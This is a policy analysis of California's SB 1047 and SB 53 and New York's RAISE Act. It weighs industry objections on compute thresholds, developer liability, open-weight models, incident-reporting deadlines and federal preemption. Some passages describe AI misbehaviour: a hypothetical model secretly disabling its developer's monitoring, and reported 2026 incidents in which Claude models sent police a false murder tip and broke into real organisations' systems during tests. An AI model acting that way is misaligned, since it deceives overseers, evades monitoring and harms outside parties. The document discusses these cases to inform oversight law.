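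BSA made a similar complaint about SB 53 in August 2025. The bill then defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would, through a "dangerous capability", "materially contribute" to casualties or damage on the scale the law still uses. A dangerous capability was a model's ability to give expert-level assistance with any of the four kinds of weapon above, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade the control of its developer or user. BSA argued that "materially contribute", "assist in" and "evade" were too broad, and that developers could not measure a model against them.

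Legislators later merged the two terms and narrowed them. To see how much the wording matters, imagine a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, clearly above the threshold. It refuses dangerous requests by default, but once someone removes the refusals, it can coach a trained biologist through making a dangerous pathogen, using facts from published papers. It can also write attack software for a person who chooses the target and directs the attack.

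| Text | Coaching the biologist | Writing the attack software |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Hazardous if the work would be much harder without the model, even though someone has to remove the refusals first | Hazardous if the damage could reach a comparable severity |
| SB 53, August 2025 | Dangerous if the help is "expert-level" | Dangerous, because helping with a cyberattack is enough |
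| SB 53 as enacted | Covered if the help is expert-level, unless the same information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" | Not covered, because a person directs the attack |

The enacted law gives a clear answer on the software, but under its definition a model could help a human attacker do more than $1 billion in damage without posing a catastrophic risk. Some cases remain uncertain, such as an AI agent that a person starts and then leaves alone for a day, because the definition requires that there be no "meaningful" human oversight, intervention or supervision, and the law doesn't define "meaningful".

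The biologist is a harder case. Each fact is public, but a set of scattered papers is arguably not similar in form to a coach who puts the facts in order and corrects mistakes. Staff seem to have taken that view, writing that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user through making one. The statute does not settle the point, and careful lawyers could disagree. The doubt comes from the exemption for public information, which was a concession to opponents.

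Staff also defended SB 53's list of harms, replying that each would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The working group had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already created. In a statement, Senator Wiener described the bill's critical safety incidents as "carefully defined". Neither reply answers BSA's point about measurement, because a developer can know why a harm is on the list without knowing how to test for it.

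How much a vague term matters depends on what it triggers. SB 1047 required a developer's certification to be made under penalty of perjury, so an unclear phrase could expose someone to prosecution. SB 53 as enacted has each large developer write its own framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It also exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. BSA was right that the definitions contain no measurable test, but in most cases the law lets the developer supply one.

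Vagueness is a bigger problem when someone has to act on the definition directly. Employees, for example, must decide whether a danger is serious enough for the law to protect them if they report it. The three associations called that standard "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. Their objection is reasonable, although the uncertainty burdens employees as much as companies.

### Drafting that would meet the objections

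The most direct way to keep a threshold up to date is to let an agency change it. Under SB 1047, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the number from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The enacted version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass in another bill. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators acted on it as quickly as they acted on SB 53, the new definition would take effect in January 2028.

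An agency could move faster, but it might then change a rule while a company was planning a training run. Lobbying would also move to the agency, where outsiders may find it harder to follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those in New York and Illinois. If California alone changed its definition, its law would differ from the other two, which would strengthen the patchwork argument.

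A lower threshold is simpler. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A tenfold cut makes up for about four and a half years of progress if efficiency doubles every 16 months, but only about two years if it triples every year. A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little danger. The EU reduces that problem by letting the regulator consider other evidence, including benchmark results and the number of users, but this makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the law applies.

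A capability test would address the objection that size isn't the same as risk, and it would cover a model like R1 if it proved dangerous. Its main drawback is that developers can't measure a model's abilities until after training, and those abilities keep changing. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same score for predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Each release would need a new test, and someone would have to decide which benchmarks count. Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development includes independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes, which resembles the outside auditing that BSA called premature.

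SB 53 also sets out what the California Department of Technology should look for in a new definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the factors, including whether developers can know before training if the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two factors favour a definition based on compute. The third is harder to satisfy with any test that depends on company data. The LessWrong commenter, for example, had estimated that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations each, but concluded after Kaplan's post that several of them had probably used fewer than 10^26.

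For startups, a revenue floor is easy to check and hard to manipulate, since SB 53 also counts affiliated companies' revenue. But it misses a company that has raised billions from investors and sold very little. It also reacts slowly, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue grew from $50 million to $2 billion in a year would not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

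SB 1047 had a different floor by the time it reached the Assembly. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. That floor does reach a rich company with no sales, but it moves in the wrong direction as computing prices fall. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to cost that much, so the law would cover fewer models just as developers were learning to build more capable ones with less computing.

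Vague harm terms need a different fix. The legislature, or an agency with authority to issue guidance, could publish worked examples like the biologist and the attack software and say whether the law covers each one. Legislators did something similar when they specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion in damage. For weapons, the law could require developers to compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, which would make "expert-level assistance" measurable. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and they involve helping people with dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. Precise examples also show developers, and anyone who wants to avoid the law, exactly what it does not cover.

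## Checking objections to liability

Trade associations use the word "liability" in their letters to mean four different things. A duty of care is a standard of conduct, such as taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a law, and it can apply even if nobody was hurt. A private lawsuit is a claim by an injured person, usually for compensation. Criminal exposure means a prosecutor could charge someone with a crime. A bill can include one of these without the others, so it helps to note which one the word refers to each time it appears.

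| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Use appropriate safeguards; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None; publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents, make no false statements |
| Who enforces the safety duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
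| What the attorney general can seek | Penalties, damages, punitive damages, court orders | Penalties, court orders | Penalties |
| Private lawsuits | Employees could seek a court order against retaliation | None | Employees can sue over retaliation |
| New crimes for unsafe models | None | None | None |

SB 1047 would not have made a developer liable for harm alone. Under the final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed, listed no such factors.

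*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) dropped the duty of care. Its findings mention "due care" as something public safety will partly depend on, but findings do not bind anyone.

None of the three texts gave injured people a new right to sue. Injured people could still sue under existing negligence law, which SB 1047 and the RAISE Act expressly left in place. But courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a new statutory duty can strengthen a private lawsuit even if the statute creates no right to sue. The associations could reasonably have raised this, but most of their letters made the much broader claim that developers would be liable for anything a user did.

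Senator Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that developers were already liable under existing law. The firm's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) replied that contracts between developers and users bar many negligence claims. The rule it cited concerns financial losses between the parties to a contract, so it would not protect a developer from a claim by a stranger injured by a weapon. The firm was right, however, that SB 1047 went beyond ordinary negligence law. The bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties for a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt.

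The objection about criminal liability came mainly from SB 1047's perjury clause, which legislators had removed by 23 August 2024. A perjury charge would have depended on what a company's own officer swore, not on a stranger's later use of the model. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) conflated the two, warning of criminal liability and then complaining that developers would have to certify a model as free of hazards even if someone else removed all its protections.

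### Harm that third parties cause

The associations' main argument is that a developer should not be liable for what other people do with its model. In March 2024, CalChamber and its coalition wrote that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the coalition sent to legislators on 23 August, days before the final votes, gives two examples. In the first, a third party fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer never used. In the second, which compares the model to an engine, a law makes engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with their engine, then holds them automatically liable even if the engine has no defect.

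CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) repeated both examples to Governor Newsom two weeks later. After he vetoed the bill, the chamber made the underlying claim again in *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which CTA also signed, made a similar point without the analogy, arguing that developers would have to anticipate every way someone could misuse their models.

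SB 1047 as passed required developers to take reasonable care. It did not require a guarantee or make liability automatic, and a developer could release a model that posed some risk if the risk was not unreasonable. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If someone combined a model with other software, the developer was not responsible unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause harm. This exclusion resembles the rule the coalition wanted for engines. The coalition's objection about vagueness was stronger, because the bill covered harm that a model "materially enabled" without defining the phrase.

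Existing law supports part of the engine analogy. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American common law called Restatements. Its Restatement on product liability says that a company that sells a sound component is usually not liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it. The seller is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in fitting it into the final design and this made the product defective. The analogy assumes that a model that can coach someone through making a weapon is a sound component, which is the point in dispute.

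The law on cars is less helpful to the associations. Several of their letters on the RAISE Act compared the bill to blaming carmakers for speeding or for every accident. Carmakers don't have to pay for every accident, but since *Larsen v. General Motors*, a 1968 federal appeals decision, courts have generally expected them to design for crashes, including those other drivers cause. A carmaker can be liable for the additional injuries that a reasonable design would have prevented.

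Objections about deliberate misuse are harder to assess. Under the Restatement, if someone's conduct is negligent because a third person is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not end the negligent person's responsibility, even if it is a crime. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest led young listeners to race each other to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection between the makers and the shooters was too remote.

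A court could reason either way about a developer whose model helped a criminal make a weapon. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a "product" under product liability law, although a negligence claim doesn't depend on that. These cases contradict the broad claim that nobody should be liable for a third party's misuse, but they support the narrower request that a bill require a close connection between the developer's conduct and the harm.

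### The letters on the RAISE Act

New York legislators answered that narrower request in the RAISE Act. Under the original March 2025 text, which the New York State Senate published, and the first amended version, called print A, a developer could be responsible for harm that another person inflicted if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

On 12 May 2025, Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and several think tanks and advocates signed *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They called the liability standard exceptionally broad because developers would have to account for the many ways third parties might misuse a model or an application someone else had built on it. This was a good objection to the original text, because a model that speeds up all kinds of research probably makes some dangerous research easier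 too, and the test did not depend on whether the developer could have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

Other parts of the letter were less accurate. The signatories wrote that the bill could require affirmative approval before a company introduced a model, but it had no approval process. They also wrote that it tied fines to a company's headcount, but the only "per employee" penalty was paid to employees the company had retaliated against. Their complaint that the bill covered developers with no ties to New York was better founded, since the original text had no section on geographical scope. Print A limited the bill to models that companies developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

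In its *Memorandum in Opposition* (9 June 2025), which addressed print A, CTA argued that the definition of "critical harm" would give developers the near-impossible task of predicting every hypothetical use of their models. This claim overstated the definition, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with limited human intervention. A developer would not have needed to predict fraudulent letters or bad medical advice on an ordinary scale. But to decide whether its model could contribute to one of those weapons, it would still have had to consider how people might modify the model or combine it with other software.

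The sponsors' clearest answer to these objections was the text of print B, which passed on 12 June. Under print B, harm by another person counted against a developer only if all of these conditions applied:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

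This protects developers at least as much as the Restatement's approach does, and the word "probable" may protect them more. Even if a developer could foresee that someone might misuse its model to make a weapon, it could argue that no particular release made this probable. Print B also ruled out private lawsuits under the act and allowed developers to argue that someone else was responsible.

The associations' opposition didn't soften. On 10 June, AI Alliance (2025) wrote that the bill rested on "untested concepts" such as whether developers could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses. Courts have little experience in applying these concepts to AI models, but foreseeability is one of the oldest ideas in negligence law. On 17 June, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) asked Governor Hochul, on behalf of NetChoice, to reject the bill. Hedger objected that developers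 would have to predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuses and would be responsible for unforeseen ones. In S6953B, the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appeared only in a clause that protected developers by excluding unforeseen misuse from their responsibility.

Hedger's criticism of the phrases "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" was stronger, since the bill did not define them. He also argued that making companies describe how they reduce risk compels speech, which raises a First Amendment problem. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not bind courts in New York. Because this objection is to disclosure, replacing a duty of care with disclosure duties would not resolve it. It applies at least as well to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

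### The ban on liability waivers

In *AB 6453* (2025), a separate letter dated 3 June 2025, CCIA focused on third-party liability and on a clause that voided certain contract terms. It offered its own version of the car analogy, in which a mechanic who modifies an engine is liable if the engine explodes, and the engine maker is not.

New York law supports CCIA up to a point. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the state's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after the buyer cut a hole in the safety gate and a worker was injured. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the court held that a maker could still be liable for failing to warn users that such a modification is dangerous. Courts also make an exception for products that makers deliberately design to work without their safety features, as in a 1986 case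 about a forklift with a removable guard. A company that publishes a model for others to modify may be closer to the forklift maker than to CCIA's engine maker.

CCIA's second objection was that the bill would stop developers from shifting liability to users as a condition of use. It said that large customers negotiate who bears which risks, while open-source developers cannot negotiate with everyone who downloads their software. They rely on standard licences, which have limited their liability since at least the first GNU General Public License. CCIA wrote that without such liability limits, open-source developers "cannot function".

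The clause in the New York State Senate's print A cancelled only terms that waived or shifted "a liability arising from a violation of this article". A developer could still use a licence to disclaim responsibility for faulty software, lost data or a user's failed product, but it could not make a customer reimburse it for a penalty it owed for breaking the RAISE Act. SB 1047 had an almost identical clause, which mattered more there because the attorney general could also recover damages.

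CCIA could have made a better case for a smaller correction. Print A did not expressly rule out private lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer might have worried that users could sue under the act despite their licences. A licence also covers only those who accept it, so a waiver would not protect a developer against claims by the victims of a weapon attack.

The sponsors removed the ban in print B. CCIA's letter came shortly before the change, but the dates alone don't show why they made it, and other groups may have asked for the same thing. Removing the ban fully met one of the letter's two objections, and the new test for third-party harm met much of the other.

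### Models that anyone can download

When a company offers a model only through its own service, it can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't do any of this with copies that others have downloaded. These open-weight models are the hardest case for developer liability, and they deserve a separate assessment even when a letter treats them as another example of third-party misuse.

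The AI Alliance argued that developers of open models cannot feasibly anticipate and mitigate malicious uses, because the people who deploy a model control how it is used. It predicted that the RAISE Act would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It added that developers might forbid New York companies to use their models, leaving startups to pay for alternatives or use older technology. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren had likewise warned that SB 1047 would lead developers to stop releasing open models. In *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that open-source developers might find it impossible to comply.

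In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models in its possession, and that this duty ended once it had released a model openly. The final text supports him, defining a full shutdown as covering models and modified copies that the developer controls. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the campaign for the bill also pointed to provisions specifying what open-source developers were not responsible for, such as what happens after another company heavily fine-tunes a model. The RAISE Act had no shutdown duty, and its cybersecurity requirements covered only models within the developer's control.

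These replies deal with what happens after a release. The AI Alliance's argument is stronger when applied to the decision to release, because both bills barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In judging that risk, the developer of an open model would have to assume that someone will remove its refusals and train it on dangerous material.

A well-funded developer can test how dangerous its model could become if others fine-tuned it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company concluded that even this copy stayed below its own threshold for high risk. Such a test can't cover techniques that people invent later, and the developer can't recall the model if a new technique makes it dangerous. But a reasonable-care standard judges a developer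 by what it could have known when it released the model.

The phrase "de facto ban" would therefore fit only models that failed such a test, or developers that could not afford one. Supporters of the bills would say that a model should not be released if anyone can cheaply turn it into a weapons adviser. A recipient of the AI Alliance's letter could ask whether the group accepts that any such models exist and, if so, what evidence should be used to identify them.

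SB 1047 did place one clearer burden on open models. The bill required developers to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as a model remained available to the public. People can keep sharing published weights indefinitely, so this duty might never have ended. An amendment could have fixed that by setting a time limit.

### One fine-tuned model under three texts

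Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $200 million, and publishes the weights without ever testing what the model can do after fine-tuning. A criminal group then spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy on data about pathogens and uses it to make a biological weapon that kills 300 people. The group's members have committed murder, and the victims' families can sue them under ordinary law, but the bills differ on what the developer owes.

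Under SB 1047 as passed, the attorney general would have a strong case, because the bill required developers to describe how their testing assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $20 million, and the state could also seek damages. The developer might respond that the group could have found the same information elsewhere, or that the original model did not materially enable the attack.

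Liability would also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. If the group had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, it would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that number of operations, the original developer was meant to remain responsible for the copy. However, the bill's definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it seems to leave out the $50,000 copy. This was probably a drafting error, since it would exclude the cheapest modifications and keep the expensive ones. The attorney general could still argue that the original model had enabled the harm. The bill was unclear on CalChamber's example, but CalChamber did not mention the faulty wording in its letters.

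Andreessen Horowitz also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill placed its safety duties on developers, and its final definition of a developer excluded startups that spent little to adapt a model.

Under the RAISE Act as passed, the developer's failure to test would probably be a violation by itself, because its safety protocol had to cover whether someone could modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. To hold the developer responsible for releasing the model, the attorney general would have to meet the conditions on third-party harm. The model might well have been a substantial factor in the harm, and the developer could have tested a fine-tuned copy or kept the weights private. Showing that the attack was a probable consequence of the release would be much harder. The maximum penalty for a first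 violation would be $10 million, and the state could not recover damages under the act.

Under SB 53 as enacted, the release itself would not break the law, however careless it was. The developer would have to report the attack as a critical safety incident. It would owe a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing tests only if its published framework had promised them. A developer that had promised less could be penalized for less, although its framework would still have to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The victims' families could sue for negligence, but their chances would be uncertain, judging by *Weirum* and *Hamilton*.

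New York's answer will be nearly the same once the chapter amendment takes effect. The bill for that amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, though developers must still report incidents within 72 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul wrote when she signed the original act that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. The amending bill has no such sentence, but it requires only the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could therefore report the attack in this example without knowing how the group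 had trained its copy.

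## Checking objections about timing

Objections about timing take two main forms. A group may accept a duty but say the law gives companies too little time to carry it out, or it may say a state should wait until the federal government has acted. A reader can check the first objection by comparing the deadline the group cites with the bill's text, with deadlines in other safety laws, and with how long real incidents took to come to light. To check the second, the reader has to find out what happened to the federal measure the group had in mind. These checks don't settle the 2024 coalition's complaint that SB 1047 required a safety finding before training, because that complaint is about the order of steps in building a model.

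### Deadlines for reporting incidents

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's final RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but allows only 72 hours for the ordinary report, which goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that the chapter amendment aligned some of the law's key definitions with California's but kept the shorter deadline.

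The two laws' deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the clause doesn't define discovery. Under New York's clause, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, the deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. A cautious company would count from whichever came first.

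Suppose that on 1 March a model secretly disables some of its developer's monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An automated check flags the logs on 10 April. An engineer reads them on 12 April and concludes that an incident probably happened, and an investigation confirms it on 20 April. New York's report is due on 15 April. California's is due on 27 April if the engineer's conclusion counts as discovery, or on 5 May if only the confirmation does. The reports would arrive 45 days after the event in New York and 57 or 65 days after it in California. In each case, the first 42 days passed before anyone at the company realized that an incident had probably happened.

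Other safety laws have similar deadlines:

| Rule | Time to report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours; 24 hours on the same condition | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies (2022) | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred |
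| New York's cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |
| California's rule for hospitals | 5 days; 24 hours for an ongoing emergency | Detecting the event |
| Federal rule for drug makers, on serious and unexpected side effects | 15 days | Receiving the information |

California's deadline is therefore at the slow end of the range, level with the rule for drug makers. California Healthline's *Quality* described the bill behind the hospital rule when the governor signed it. New York's 72-hour deadline is the usual one in cybersecurity, and the department that will receive the AI reports already applies it to banks. The comparison with cybersecurity is limited because security teams have long experience recognising break-ins, while developers have little experience recognising deceptive models.

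### Requests for flexibility and a right to cure

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet asked for a flexible reporting deadline in SB 53, not a longer one. In a July 2025 letter, quoted that month in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, their coalition wrote that "even if 15 days is a reasonable reporting period", the rule should be flexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. According to the committee, the three groups repeated the sentence almost word for word in September.

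The September text already addressed most of this objection. A report needs only the same four short items as New York's. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report, according to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The groups did not explain what further flexibility they wanted or offer wording for it.

The associations could have made a better case about the judgment a company has to make before it can report. Deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" might take weeks of testing, and a company could fear that an early report would be used against it. A clause saying that a provisional report is not an admission would deal with that fear. In a letter to Congress about cyber incidents, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) and more than 30 other organisations asked for similar legal protection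 for companies that report.

BSA signed the same 2021 letter, whose signatories asked for a deadline of "not less than 72 hours". In August 2025 it called SB 53's deadline, which was five times as long, unreasonable. BSA could reply that 72 hours was a minimum, and that SB 53's definition of an incident then included harmless access to model weights. The second point mostly stopped applying in September, when legislators limited that part of the definition to incidents that cause death or injury. The letter's signatories also objected to making companies report what they "reasonably believed" had happened. In 2022 Congress adopted the 72-hour deadline but still required companies to report incidents they reasonably believed had happened.

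The associations complained less about the deadline in New York, where it is shorter. BSA and CCIA signed *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* in May 2025, and the letter contains no objection to the 72-hour deadline. The letters that CCIA, AI Alliance and NetChoice sent separately in June don't contain one either. This doesn't prove that they found the deadline workable, because a group trying to defeat a bill has less reason to negotiate its details. But an association that now calls 72 hours impossible should be able to explain why it didn't object then.

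The coalition also asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days, so that enforcement would focus "on compliance and not punishment". The request makes sense for some duties. If a company leaves the list of supported languages out of a transparency report, it can publish the list, and nobody has lost much. It makes less sense for the others:

- **A late incident report.** The state can't send a notice about an incident it doesn't know of. A company that stayed silent would risk nothing until someone found out, and would then have another 60 days.
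- **A release without the promised tests.** The company can run the tests within 60 days, but the public already has the model.
- **A false statement about risk.** A correction doesn't help people who have already relied on the statement.

Legislators did not add a right to cure to SB 53. A narrower version, limited to missing or incomplete documents, would have addressed the groups' complaint about paperwork errors without weakening the reporting deadline. The groups overstated that complaint when they wrote that the bill imposed a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. That is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

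### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show how long it can take a company to inform the people affected. In one of them, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The public learned of the incident on 9 October, 83 days after it happened, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

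The delay was longer in an earlier case, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises after being told the targets were fictional. The earliest incidents date from April, according to PBS, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before compromising a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

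These intervals are measured from the event, but both states' deadlines start only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Shortening California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours would have cut these months-long intervals by at most 12 days. How quickly developers notice incidents matters more, and both laws are weak on this. They require large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, and penalise those that don't follow their own description, but set no minimum standard for monitoring.

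SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of these incidents, since nobody died or was injured. The July 2025 text also required reports when a loss of control damaged property, so the break-ins might have counted. But lawyers could argue about whether a model that follows its instructions in a badly configured test is out of control.

Detection of model misconduct is improving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A company with such a tool would know about the behaviour it detects within minutes, so a four-item report in 72 hours would be realistic. The tool does not help with kinds of misconduct it has not been trained to detect.

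Official evidence on SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents has not yet appeared. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's equivalent starts a year later. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be redacted even from the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). To judge whether 15 days is too short, legislators could ask the Office of Emergency Services how many reports arrived late and how many companies later amended theirs.

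### What became of the federal measures

The case for waiting looked reasonable in 2024. In a letter of 8 May on SB 1047, ten associations wrote that it would make more sense to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, "complete its work first", after which legislators could consider safety protocols based on its standards (SIIA, 2024). The associations also cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government when training them and to share their safety test results. In his veto message that September, Governor Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that was developing guidance on national security risks.

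President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, about eight months after the letter, which ended the duty to share test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require regular reporting but had not finished it. NIST published guidance on generative AI in July 2024, but its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which was closer to SB 1047's subject, was still a second draft when Biden left office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards voluntary agreements with companies. The center still tests models for national security risks.

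Although nobody could have known in May 2024 who would win the presidential election, any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day, and NIST's guidance is voluntary even when final. A state that waited for either would not have been waiting for a binding rule. SB 53 later addressed the coalition's point about standards without a delay by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, including ones published after the law took effect.

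Federal efforts in 2025 focused on stopping state laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed in December. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating federal safety duties in their place.

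President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Mintz (2026), it supported a "minimally burdensome" federal system and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with this policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal statute.

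The newest measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

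In August 2025 BSA called SB 53's outside audits, which would have started in 2030, premature. Sixteen months later, six of the largest AI companies promised in the accord to hire auditors three years before SB 53 would have required them. The accord has no statutory penalty, whereas SB 53's audits would have been compulsory. Still, it is now hard to argue that developers can't find or work with auditors before 2030.

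As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Someone who took the coalition's advice in May 2024 would still be waiting for a binding federal rule 31 months later.

### The patchwork argument

The patchwork argument doesn't depend on any particular federal measure. NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), Hedger's letter to Governor Hochul, argues that AI services operate nationwide and that contradictory state laws would create an "untenable compliance nightmare". The May 2025 coalition objected that New York would become a "de facto national regulator". This is the strongest form of the argument, because a developer can't easily release different models in New York and California. The strictest state may in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there.

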